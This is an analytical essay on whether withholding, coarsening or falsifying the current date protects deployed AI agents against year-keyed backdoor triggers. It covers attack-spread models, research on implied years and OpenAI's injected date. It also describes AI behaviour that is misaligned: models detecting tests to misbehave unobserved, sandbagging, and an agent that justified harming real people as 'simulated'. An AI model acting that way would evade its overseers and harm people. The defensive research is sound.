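Moving the clock forward with each tool call can look suspicious. In *Trilemma* (2026), the agents that treated their environment as simulated mostly did so because they noticed this. A more convincing false clock would run at normal speed, a fixed number of years behind the real one, but it would still conflict with the other sources in the table. If the clock shows 2024 and the newest commit is from 2026, an agent looking for a bug has good reason to investigate the clock.

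Such suspicion could also mislead the operator, who might credit the false dates for good behavior that occurred only because the instances detected something artificial.

### Seeing the date without believing it

A model can see the true date and still reject it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an agent whose system prompt contained no date. In 12% of its answers about whether a certain person was real, the agent cited the year 2026, which it had taken from the system clock or certificates, as a sign that its surroundings were simulated. The year was correct, but the agent apparently expected an earlier one, as a model would if it relied on a default year from training.

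Such doubt might stop a year-keyed trigger if the backdoor depends on what year the model infers. But a backdoor that reacts to the characters "2026" would fire even if the model treated the date as fake. The steering result from Price and colleagues suggests that some backdoors depend at least partly on the inferred year, so withholding the date could offer some protection even after the date leaks.

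Withholding the date also gives an agent one more reason to mistake the real world for a test, and a true date in the prompt might remove that reason. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often justified harmful actions against real people by claiming that they were simulated, though the date appeared in that reasoning far less often than other clues.

### Closing one route leaves others open

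The coding agent illustrates Matsuoka's general argument about hidden triggers. Even if the harness stops supplying the date line, a trigger can still draw on the user's words, the clock, commits and certificates in the environment, or notes in memory from an earlier session.

Matsuoka also describes three ways for an attack to reach many instances, with $\wedge$ meaning "and":

$$Q_{\text{pre}} = C \wedge R_I \wedge R_T, \qquad Q_{\text{seed}} = C \wedge R_S \wedge R_T, \qquad Q_{\text{worm}} = C \wedge R_P$$

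$C$ stands for the six conditions that every large attack needs, from a hidden rule to a failure of recovery. In $Q_{\text{pre}}$, a released model or add-on carries the hidden rule to many instances ($R_I$), and a trigger reaches them later ($R_T$). In $Q_{\text{seed}}$, the instances start out clean and pick up the rule after release, for example from a shared memory ($R_S$), before a trigger reaches them. In $Q_{\text{worm}}$, compromised instances pass the attack on to others ($R_P$).

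A date line that changes everywhere on 1 January satisfies $R_T$ without any effort from the attacker. If the operator removes it, the clocks on the instances' machines can still supply the date. The attacker can also email the date to agents that read email or publish it on a page they are likely to visit. This takes more effort and leaves evidence, so withholding the date makes the attack harder.

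Even an operator who blocked every broadcast of the trigger would leave $Q_{\text{worm}}$ open. Matsuoka shows that a defender who can't remove any of the six conditions in $C$ has to block either both $R_T$ and $R_P$ or all three of $R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$.

This conclusion comes from reasoning about the three routes, not from an experiment. Matsuoka may have missed a route. If so, the combinations he recommends might not be enough, but the argument that removing the date line is insufficient would be stronger.

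His analysis also points to defenses that work even when the model knows the year. He lists five requirements for data theft: access to a secret, an active trigger, authority to act, an outbound connection, and an attacker who can receive the data. Withholding the date targets the trigger. If the coding agent's machine can connect only to approved addresses, it cannot send stolen passwords directly to the attacker, whatever the year.

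Such limits have drawbacks too. Matsuoka cites CaMeL, a system that keeps untrusted data from controlling what an agent does. It completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while maintaining its security guarantee. But with these limits, the operator doesn't have to find and disguise every date in a project.

The threat is still partly hypothetical. Matsuoka found no public record of a complete attack and, in the sources he reviewed, no forensic confirmation of a trained-in backdoor in any publicly released model. He warns that this does not prove that no such backdoor exists.

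In July 2025, an attacker slipped destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. A syntax error kept the malicious code from running. The attack did not depend on a date, so withholding the date would have made no difference.

### When instances exchange messages

An operator who withholds the date from most instances might still fail if the instances can communicate with each other. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Instances that can exchange messages can also compare dates.

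If the operator has withheld the date, one instance that finds it can give it to all the others. If each instance has been given a different date, the instances can compare them and learn that most must be false, but not which one is true. They would then need better evidence, such as the newest commit or certificate any of them has seen. The maximum in the formula above would be taken over the sources of all instances, not just one.

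A model instance can come across the date without looking for it. Coding agents often leave notes for the next agent, and a note might include a log with timestamps. Reading that note could be enough to trigger a backdoor that responds automatically to the year.

Matsuoka calculates how a compromise might spread between two groups of agents, and the same arithmetic can describe the spread of a date. His example uses invented values:

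$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.40 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top row describes networked agents, which can write messages or shared files. Applied to dates, it means that each networked agent passes the date to an average of 0.75 other networked agents and 0.40 agents in a more isolated group. The bottom row describes the isolated group, whose members each pass the date to an average of 0.55 networked agents and 0.45 isolated ones.

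The spread would die out within either group alone, because each agent informs fewer than one other, but it continues when the groups inform each other. It grows because the product of the two cross-group numbers ($0.40 \times 0.55 = 0.22$) exceeds the product of the amounts by which the two within-group numbers fall below one ($0.25 \times 0.55 = 0.1375$). In the long run, the number of newly informed agents grows by a factor of about 1.09 per round.

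Matsuoka's second set of invented values represents a fleet with isolated messages, checks on shared files and faster removal of compromised agents. The factor falls to 0.38, and the spread dies out. These controls would probably work less well against dates than against malicious instructions, because a timestamp in a shared file looks harmless and often has a legitimate use.

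## What changes inside a model when it is told a different year

Even if an operator closes every date leak, a false or missing date line protects against a year-keyed trigger only if it changes whatever the trigger depends on inside the model. An operator can't count on that, because in experiments by van Adrichem and colleagues, a new year in the prompt often changed the year a model reported but not its verb tenses.

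### Two measures of the current year

The reported year is the year a model gives when asked. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave each model ten requests, such as a direct question about the year or a request for a story that begins with the current year. They averaged each model's most likely answers.

The implied year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there" and measured how likely it was to continue with a past-tense verb (was, were) or with a present or future one (is, are, will). They repeated this for a range of years. The implied year is the first for which the past tense is the less likely choice:

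$$y_{\text{implied}} = \min\{\, y : p_y(\text{past}) < p_y(\text{present or future}) \,\}$$

A model that continues "In 2025 there" with "was" and "In 2026 there" with "will" has an implied year of 2026.

Models acquire the two years at different stages of training. The implied year comes from pretraining, when a model learns to continue text. In 13 models that had only this training, it differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It also changed during the training of OLMo 2, a family of open models whose training data is public. OLMo 2 learns from general web text first and then from a smaller, curated collection. Between these stages, the implied year rose from 2021 to 2023 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 2022 to 2024 in the 7-billion-parameter model. The reported year settles only later, when the model learns to follow instructions.

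### What the date line changes

The main experiment used the smaller OLMo 2 model, fine-tuned on conversations whose system prompt gave the current year as 2023. The researchers then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. The model reported the year in the prompt in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but the year implied by its use of tense matched the prompt in only 1.7% (six cases). A copy fine-tuned without a year in the system prompt reported the right year about half the time and did no better on tense.

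Counting only exact matches misses smaller shifts. The year implied by the model's tenses changed with the prompt but stayed between 2019 and 2030. It was 2020 when the prompt gave the year as 2017, 2029 when the prompt gave 2029, and 2024 when the prompt gave 2041. A date line may therefore have some effect on tense for years close to the training cutoff, which are the years a present-day attacker is most likely to choose.

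Other models varied widely. The table gives the share of the 351 years for which each measure exactly matched the year in the system prompt.

| Model | Reported year matched | Implied year matched |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 29.6% | 25.6% |
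| Qwen 3.5, 0.8 billion | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, 2 billion | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 100% | 53.3% |

Model size does not explain the pattern. The Qwen model with 9 billion parameters reported every year correctly but barely changed its tenses, while the largest Qwen model used tenses that fit the year in the prompt more than half the time. Among the three larger Gemma models, the tenses fit less often as size increased. All of these are open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies deploy as agents.

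### Retraining and editing

Retraining moved the implied year further than prompting did, but mostly forward, while an operator using this defense would usually want to move it into the past. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of the small OLMo 2 model on instruction data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The reported year came within a year of the target in all eight copies. The implied year reached 2029, 2040 and 2050 for targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, but only 2022 for a target of 2223. The method failed for past targets, as 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017 all produced an implied year of 2020.

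Weight editing, which alters a small part of a model to change a particular association, worked on either the reported year or the implied year, but not on both together. Edits aimed at the reported year produced the target year in all eight cases but left the implied year between 2020 and 2023. Edits aimed at tense brought the implied year within six years of every target but left the reported year at 2022 or 2023.

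The two measures also depend on different processing inside the model. Researchers found a single direction in the internal activity of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that links a year to a tense. When they copied the value along that direction from a sentence about one year into a sentence about another, the predicted tense changed to match. In the early layers, this also worked with numbers taken from arithmetic expressions, such as the 1953 in "16 * 1850 + 1953". A backdoor that relied on those layers might respond to an invoice number as readily as to a year.

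### Could a trigger use the implied year?

A false date might not stop a trigger that depends on the year implied by the model's verb tenses. This is an inference, because van Adrichem and colleagues tested no backdoors. When a prompt tells the small OLMo 2 model that the year is 2005, the model reports 2005 but uses tenses that fit 2020. A threshold trigger for 2020 would still fire if it depended on the same information as the tenses.

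Such a trigger would work poorly as a time bomb, however, because the implied year is stored in the weights, which don't change when the calendar year does. If nothing in the prompt can change that implied year, the trigger is either on from the first day of deployment, when tests have a good chance of exposing it, or off for as long as the model is in use. To follow the calendar, the trigger needs an input that changes with the date. If that input is the date line, as it could be in the largest Qwen model, a false date line can also keep the trigger off.

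The trigger could instead depend on date leaks, and Price and colleagues' steering result suggests that some backdoors use an internal representation of the date. But a trigger tied directly to the date line is the simpler explanation for the credential-stealing agent and the *Sleeper Agents* models.

False dates in the past create another problem. A model can't run before people have written the text it learned from, so a model with an implied year of 2023 has evidence against any earlier date in its prompt, though it may not use that evidence. Zahran and colleagues found that Llama models sometimes react to a similar conflict between two lines of the prompt. When the date was far from the training cutoff printed just above it, such as 1941 or 3846, the models often refused harmless test questions and sometimes remarked on the mismatch. Moving the printed cutoff to before 1941 restored most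 of the smaller model's lost accuracy. An operator who uses false dates should therefore choose dates after the printed cutoff or change that line as well.

### Telling a model to forget recent years

Besides telling a model what day it is, an operator could instruct it to act as if it knew nothing after a certain date, which researchers call a prompted knowledge cutoff. They study it mainly to test forecasting on events that have already happened, but it also shows how much of a model's knowledge an instruction can suppress.

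Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested whether a prompt can make a model answer as if its knowledge ended earlier. They used three kinds of question. Some asked directly about a fact that had changed, such as who is president. Others asked for the meaning of a word like "TikTok", which once meant only the sound of a clock. The hardest asked about a consequence of an event that the model was supposed not to know about. For example, a model told that its cutoff is 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know that the pandemic delayed them to 2021.

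The instruction worked on about 82.5% of the direct questions and 70% of the word meanings, but on only 19.2% of the questions about consequences. The models could avoid a forbidden fact when asked about it directly, but were much worse at removing its influence from other answers. Models trained to reason at length did better on the questions about consequences, with success rates of 70% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48% to 53% for OpenAI's o3.

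Better prompts help models keep to an assigned cutoff date. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models restate their cutoff in a sentence and then recall a few relevant facts with their years before answering. They tested this on 900 historical events that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could date correctly, setting the cutoff up to nine years before each event and asking whether it had ever happened. The model answered that the event had not happened 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% of the time with the two added steps, so it still failed about one time in ten even though the questions named the event directly.

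A model that gives a correct-looking answer may still be using its knowledge of later events. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to forecast events as if it were the start of 2023. Some of the events had happened before the models' training cutoffs and others after. If the instruction had worked, the models would have forecast both groups about equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them.

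The later events might have been harder to predict, so Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. They measured error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1). DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had an average error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier. GPT-5.1 was slightly better on events that neither model could know about.

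Reasoning models had the largest gaps in this study, although 98.8% of their written reasoning did not refer to anything after the false date. Gao and colleagues found that reasoning helps, but they counted whether a model switched to the answer that fit the earlier date, which a model can work out by reasoning about what people expected at the time, whereas Li and colleagues measured whether hidden knowledge still improved a forecast. An operator's agent could therefore reason as though it were 2023 while information about later years still affected what it does.

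This matters less when the trigger year is later than the training cutoff. A model whose training data ends in 2025 has no learned information from 2026 to suppress, only predictions about that year and any dates it receives during use.

### With no date, a model still assumes one

A model can consistently give the same year even when the date is withheld. Before instruction training, the small OLMo 2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. After instruction training, both OLMo 2 models answered 2023 on all ten prompts.

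Part of this uniformity comes from learning to follow instructions, regardless of the dates in the training data. When Van Adrichem and colleagues removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more from the instruction data and retrained the small model, it gave 2021 on all nine prompts that produced a year. But the copies trained on shifted years showed that the years in the data determine which year the model gives.

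Withholding the date may therefore put every instance of a model on the same default year, though this is again an inference. Whether that is safe depends on the trigger. The table assumes that the true year is 2027, that no date leaks to the model, and that the trigger depends on the year the model would report.

| Trigger | Default year | With the true date | With no date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 or later | 2025 | Fires | Does not fire |
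| 2026 or later | 2026 | Fires | Fires |
| 2027 only | 2026 | Fires | Does not fire |
| 2026 only | 2026 | Does not fire | Fires |

When the default year is earlier than the trigger year, withholding the date prevents the failures in every instance, even after the trigger year arrives, rather than just staggering them. The last row shows the opposite case. An equality trigger for 2026 would have expired by 2027, but an operator who removed the date would reactivate it in every instance at once.

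An upgrade can have the same effect. If an operator replaces a model whose default year is 2025 with one whose default year is 2026, and both contain a threshold trigger for 2026, every instance crosses the threshold on the day of the switch. The operator can reduce this risk by testing each new model without a date and moving instances over a few at a time. Freezing the date at an earlier year that the developer has tested avoids relying on the default.

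Answers would also vary more in deployment than the ten identical ones suggest. The researchers always took the model's most likely answer, but the average probability of that answer was only 60% in the small model and 52.5% in the larger one. Operators often let a model choose among likely words at random instead. If 10,000 instances of the small model each wrote down the year before starting work, perhaps 6,000 would write 2023 and many of the rest would write something else. A trigger that responds to the written year could therefore fire in a scattered minority of instances. A trigger that depends on the model's internal state before writing would probably behave more uniformly.

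A model's factual knowledge doesn't clearly indicate its default year either. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked models for the latest holder of each of 18 titles and offices, such as Olympic host city. The instruction-trained OLMo 2 models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave answers that were current at their training cutoff only 25% of the time. A trigger built on this kind of knowledge would be unreliable, at least in models this small.

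### Effects on ordinary answers and on monitoring

Changing the date also changes a model's answers to questions unrelated to dates. Zahran and colleagues compared pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026 and found that switching dates turned a median of 6.6% of test answers from right to wrong or the reverse. The changes mostly canceled out, so overall scores moved by only about 2 percentage points. With randomized dates, two instances given the same task would disagree somewhat more often. Much of this variation exists already, since moving the date forward by a single day changed 4.3% of answers.

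An operator can't avoid the effect by finding a good date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on math problems, but a date that helped one model was no more likely than chance to help another. Rewording the system prompt had an effect of similar size in the one model they checked, which suggests that the models were reacting more to a changed prompt than to the meaning of the date.

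Dates far from the present cause more wrongful refusals than nearby ones. The larger Llama model that Zahran and colleagues tested refused 24% to 31% of safe requests that resembled unsafe ones when given dates such as 1941, 1963 and two in the distant future, up from 9%. No date between 2024 and 2026 had a statistically significant effect on such refusals in any of their six models. These results favor false dates within a few years of the real one, although a narrow range leaves an operator fewer distinct dates to assign to different instances.

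False dates can also interfere with other defenses. Zahran and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful requests from the internal activity of a small Llama model and calibrated them to flag 1% of harmless requests at one date. With the date set to 1963, the probes flagged 10% to 12% of harmless requests. Under some dates in December 2024 and in January, they missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 2.4% at the original date. An operator who combines randomized dates with this kind of monitoring would have to calibrate the monitor across the range of dates the instances receive.

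## OpenAI's injected date and tests run on a false date

An operator can control the date a model is given only if nobody else supplies one. In August 2025, developers whose software sent requests to GPT-5 through OpenAI's programming interface (API) found that OpenAI was adding the real date to those requests.

### A date above the developer's instructions

In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date without supplying one, and it answered correctly. When he added his own system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his instructions had not replaced the hidden text. Another developer, Tommy Hughes, got the model to reproduce what appeared to be that text, which began "Current date: 2025-08-15". Willison couldn't confirm the wording but thought it was probably accurate. A complaint on OpenAI's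 developer forum, *TO OPENAI*, reproduces a similar message with the same date and a training cutoff of October 2024.

Willison assumed that the hidden text takes precedence over the developer's instructions. An operator of GPT-5 therefore could not withhold the date. A vaguer or false date would only have appeared below the true one. A backdoor triggered by the characters "2026" could still have fired on the true date, and a randomized date could have given it a second line to fire on.

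For later models, OpenAI describes this date as being in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Using a single clock for every customer helps an attacker who wants a trigger to fire everywhere at once. A user in Los Angeles would be talking to a model that had been given the date 1 January 2027 from 4 p.m. on New Year's Eve 2026. With templates that read each host computer's local clock, the year could change up to 26 hours apart around the world, though many servers run on UTC.

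Developers objected for other reasons. The forum complaint lists wrong dates for customers in other time zones, broken scheduling software, and the cost of extra reasoning while the model works out which date to follow. One participant added that the date line invalidates the cache at midnight UTC. Providers save money by storing a model's work on the start of a prompt and reusing it for later prompts that start with the same text. When a date near the top changes, the provider has to process everything after it again.

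Randomizing could have a similar drawback. If each instance had its own date near the top of the prompt, instances could share very little cached computation. An operator could avoid most of this by putting the date at the end of the prompt.

### Two dates in one simulation

The injected date caused a different problem for Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses. Its simulations were set on a fixed future date. The company's Lukas Petersson described the problem in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* (2025).

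The simulation gave GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, the date 10 August 2026. In its reasoning, the model wrote that its "system date" was 17 September 2025, and that it would mention the conflict and ask whether to simulate a business starting on the later date. In another trace, it wrote that the simulation seemed simplified because suppliers would accept payment and deliver goods after a simple email. It also wrote that the simulation would deduct a daily fee of $2.

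Petersson concluded that the date revealed the simulation to the model, which then began to question other parts of it. The first trace clearly supports the conclusion about the date. The evidence that the date led to the later doubts is weaker, because he reports no comparison runs with matching dates, and the model might have noticed the undemanding suppliers anyway. The traces also don't show that the model ran the business differently. Petersson's concern that it might is based on other evidence that models change their behavior when they know they are in a simulation, for example by deliberately underperforming.

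Andon Labs could have avoided the conflict by inserting the real date at each run, but then it couldn't have repeated exactly the same test on later models. It chose a future date because newer models would know about events after any fixed date in the past.

An OpenAI employee asked in the comments whether a setting to override the date would help and promised to seriously consider it. His main worry was that adding many small options would make the interface confusing. He later wrote that the change would not come soon, although the responsible team was mostly in favor.

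### One model in four rejects the developer's date

In February 2026, another developer had the same problem while testing a scheduling agent. The agent's prompt contained search results from a particular day, so the developer wanted every test to run as if it were that day. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a simplified example in which the developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026 and asked them for the date.

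GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models answered 6 February. GPT-5-mini answered 12 February, the real date, and explained that the developer's instruction conflicted with a system message it had to follow.

GPT-5-mini may have been the only one of the four models with two dates to choose between, so these results don't show that three models chose a false date over a true one. A reply in the same thread reproduces what its writer took to be GPT-5.2's hidden instructions, and that text contains no date. Google's API apparently didn't supply one either. *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling* (tanaikech, 2025) had found that Gemini used the correct date when the developer's instructions provided it and otherwise answered that it didn't know the date.

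The test is also very small, with one reported answer per model. Because the wording "Behave as though" makes the pretense explicit, the test doesn't show how a model would react to a false date presented as fact.

### Who supplies the date now

OpenAI later made the practice official for at least one model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* tells developers to drop the current date from their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, and to add a date only for a special purpose, such as giving a user's local time or the day a policy takes effect. It doesn't explain how the model gets the date.

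OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* and *Using GPT-6* omit this advice and don't mention the date. OpenAI may have stopped adding the date, or may only have stopped discussing it. An operator can repeat Willison's test, but a model that declines to give the date might still have received it.

Anthropic's system prompts give the Claude apps up-to-date information, including the current date, at the start of each conversation, but updates to these prompts don't apply to the API (Anthropic, *System prompts*). The prompt dated 9 November 2026 in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a slot for the current date and time near its end. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found the same slot in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 and noted that putting it late in the prompt makes sense for caching.

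According to a newer copy of Anthropic's index page, the company publishes only one version of each current prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats, and Willison notes that the prompts for its coding agent, Claude Code, are also missing.

Google leaves the date to the developer. Tabbit, a third-party site, reproduces a Google template for Gemini 3 Flash that instructs the model to follow the provided current time and to remember that the year is 2026. Tabbit adds that the developer's application should fill in the year at runtime.

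| Service | Who supplies the date | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 API (August 2025) | OpenAI | Can add another date but can't remove OpenAI's |
| GPT-5.5 API | OpenAI, in UTC | Probably the same |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 APIs | Not stated in OpenAI's guides | Unclear without testing |
| Claude apps | Anthropic | Nothing, since Anthropic writes the prompt |
| Claude API | Apparently the developer | Can withhold, coarsen or randomize it |
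| Gemini API | Apparently the developer | Can withhold, coarsen or randomize it |

The entry for the Claude API relies partly on Petersson's 2025 remark that only OpenAI gave the date to models through its API. A provider could also apply the defense itself, for every customer at once. But many customers need the date and would probably add it back.

An operator who supplied a false date would also need to change other parts of the prompt. The published Claude Opus 5 prompt tells the model to answer as a well-informed person in May 2026 would when talking to someone from the current date. If an operator set that date to a day in 2023, the prompt would describe a conversation with someone from the past. In Zahran and colleagues' tests, this kind of mismatch between date and cutoff led Llama models to refuse harmless questions.

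### Would varied dates hide a test or reveal it?

Andon Labs' experience suggests that a false date can give a test away. If false dates were also common in real use, however, they would no longer distinguish a test from ordinary work. Let $c$ be a conflict between the stated date and other evidence. A model that weighs this clue correctly would update its odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{test} \mid c)}{P(\text{real use} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{test})}{P(c \mid \text{real use})} \times \frac{P(\text{test})}{P(\text{real use})}$$

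The table applies this to three invented cases, all assuming that 1% of conversations are tests.

| Practice | Tests with a date conflict | Real conversations with a date conflict | Chance that a conversation with a conflict is a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only testers commonly use false dates | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| Testers and operators both do | 90% | 60% | 1.5% |
| Only operators commonly do | 5% | 60% | 0.1% |

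The middle row is the best argument that randomizing helps testing. Date conflicts still appear, but the model can infer little from them, so one that behaves well only under observation would have to find another clue. The last row shows the danger of operators randomizing while testers use correct dates. A conflict then becomes evidence of real use, and a model that wants to misbehave unobserved can use it to decide when to do so.

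Randomizing therefore hides tests only if testers draw their dates the same way operators do. An outside company such as Andon Labs would have to know which dates each operator uses and be able to set them. The model would also have to learn that odd dates occur in deployment. A model trained before the practice became common might still treat every odd date as a sign of a test.

A model that wrongly suspects a test during real use could become safer or more dangerous. If it is hiding bad intentions, the suspicion gives it a reason to keep behaving well. But the agent that Järviniemi and colleagues studied justified harming real people by claiming that they were simulated, and false dates would give such an agent more support for that claim. Neither effect matters for a backdoor that responds automatically to a year in the prompt.

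A model may also detect the test from evidence other than the date line. One commenter on Petersson's post argued that deployed models will predictably have internet access, so a model without it can infer that it is probably still in testing. A fake internet is hard to build when the false date is in the future, because nobody in 2025 knew what the web would contain in 2026, and the model could look for inconsistencies.

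Past dates are easier to support with real material, provided they fall after the model's training cutoff. In 2028, an operator could show saved web pages from 2027 to a model with a 2026 cutoff. Operators randomizing the date would therefore have a few believable years to choose from for older models, but almost none for new ones.

### Stating future years before release

Developers can also use false dates during training and testing, so that a year-keyed trigger fires before the model reaches users. The idea appeared in January 2024 in the online discussion of Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*. Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, had argued that the models pursued their hidden goal even in situations unlike their training. The researcher Nora Belrose was unconvinced because nearly every prompt still stated the year. The date line itself did not worry her, since "you can always spoof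 the date during training to include future years."

For each training conversation, the developer would state a year picked at random from a wide range, such as 2020 to 2050, regardless of the conversation's topic. If the model has a backdoor triggered by the year 2031, some conversations will activate it. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of good behavior with the trigger present. In reinforcement learning, the model misbehaves and receives a lower score if the scoring detects the harm.

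Random future dates would cover the trigger year even if the developer didn't know it. With 100,000 training conversations and 31 possible years, each year would appear in about 3,200 conversations. If the trigger were a single day, that day would appear in only about nine conversations.

Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean data didn't weaken their backdoor, but all their clean examples had dates before 2026. Clean examples dated 2026 might work better because they would contradict the backdoor directly. The team's two papers and the *Sleeper Agents* discussion don't report trying this, so it's unknown whether such examples would erase the backdoor.

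Training on too narrow a range of years could make matters worse. Adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes hid the backdoor by teaching the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. If the training years stopped at 2030, a model triggered by any year from 2026 onward might learn to misbehave only from 2031. The developer also has to avoid teaching the model to ignore the date line altogether. One way is to include questions whose right answers depend on the stated year.

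Testing a model with future dates and randomizing the dates of deployed instances can both make a backdoor fire early, but a tester can use dummy credentials and a sealed machine, and testing gives no user a wrong date. Randomizing could still catch backdoors that tests miss, since real users give the model a wider range of tasks and a trigger may require both a year and a particular kind of request. That is a reason to test first and consider randomizing only for the remaining risk.

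The injected date interferes with such tests. Andon Labs was already running a model under a future date, though not to look for backdoors. Suppose GPT-5-mini had contained a backdoor triggered when the model treated 2026 as the current year. In September 2025, it would have followed OpenAI's 2025 date over the simulation's 2026 date and behaved well. The test would have found nothing, but the backdoor could still have fired in January. OpenAI could test for such a trigger by changing the date in its hidden line, but its customers couldn't change that line.

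### Subtler cues and recognizable fakes

Belrose considered the date line the easy case. She thought a scheming model would have to judge from subtle cues whether an attempt to seize power could succeed, and that a false year alone wouldn't persuade it. She expected such behavior to involve much more of the model's thinking, so ordinary fine-tuning would change it substantially. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the discussion, agreed that the paper's backdoors were extremely simple and depended on roughly one word in a particular place, which he thought future work could improve on.

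Simpler backdoors can also evade this defense. An attacker could combine a stated year with a headline trigger like the one Price and colleagues built, so that the model misbehaves only when the date line and a recent document agree. Training that changes only the date line would never activate this backdoor. A developer could also shift the dates in emails and files, but can't supply news of events that haven't happened yet.

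As with a false clock, a model might also behave well only because it has recognized that the date is fake. Reading the model's reasoning for remarks like GPT-5-mini's about its "system date" can partly check for this.

### Is it wrong to lie to a model about the date?

Another objection to false dates is that people may later need models to believe what they are told. The research organization Forethought describes the general problem in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*. A company might want to offer some benefit to a model whose goals differ from its own, in return for cooperation. The model would have good reason to doubt the offer, because people routinely lie to models in tests and developers control most of what models see.

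The draft doesn't discuss dates, but the worry applies to them. Companies now tell most of these lies in tests, but randomizing the date would put a false statement into most ordinary conversations. Models could learn about the practice from published descriptions. The date also matters for deals, because a model can't judge a promise to do something in 2030 if it doesn't know whether 2030 has already passed.

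Forethought proposes putting a pair of special markers, called honesty tags, around certain statements. The company would promise not to deceive the model within the tags, with narrow exceptions. It would use the tags rarely and filter them out of users' messages. False dates outside the tags would not break this promise. The draft also allows for researchers' need to put models in invented situations, and is mainly meant to rule out fake offers of cooperation. Stating future years in training and tests would therefore fit the policy fairly well.

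Routinely giving deployed models false dates fits the draft less well. The draft says models should not treat missing tags as significant evidence of deception, but if most untagged dates were false, a model would be right to distrust them. Putting the true date inside the tags would solve that problem but defeat the defense, because the date would then be in the prompt, where it could set off a trigger.

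Withholding the date or coarsening it to "the 2020s" largely avoids the objection because neither involves a false statement. Freezing the date at an earlier year and setting a false clock both involve a lie.

However, withholding the date isn't entirely honest, because it often works by relying on the model's mistaken assumption that it is still an earlier year. The operator could tell the model that the date has been left out and that its own guess is probably too early, but the model may then revise its guess to the trigger year.

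An operator who randomizes the date could likewise tell every instance that its stated date may be false. This would remove most of the deception and still protect against a backdoor that reacts only to the digits in the date line. It would help less against a backdoor that depends on the year the model infers, because the warning could lead the model to infer the real date from other evidence.

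## Gemini 3 without the date, and what users would lose

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that it kept answering 2024, the last year in its training data, and called the news articles, images and search screenshots he showed it fabrications. Karpathy wrote, in a post quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, that the model also listed "dead giveaways" that real Wikipedia entries were AI-generated. He had forgotten to switch on its search tool, and when he turned it on, the model checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologized.

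Withholding the date may therefore cause a model to fall back on an outdated default year and reject correct information from its user. Neither report says whether Karpathy's prompt contained a date, though, so the episode shows the effect of missing search more clearly than that of a missing date line.

### True dates that Gemini took for errors

Developers had reported similar trouble with Gemini 2.5 since April 2025. In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, one of them was debugging a script when the model's reasoning attributed the 2025 timestamps in the output to a faulty clock. When he told it that the date was 3 April 2025, it replied that the date was 3 April 2024 and again suggested that his clock might be wrong. Another developer, who was working on a company's user-account system, wrote that the model kept blaming a wrong date in the environment, which sends the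 user looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

Having the correct date did not always prevent errors. In *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*, the model correctly gave the date as 3 April 2025 but treated the California fires of January 2025 as a future event. It advised the user to rewrite events from January to March as projections, which would have added errors to a correct document.

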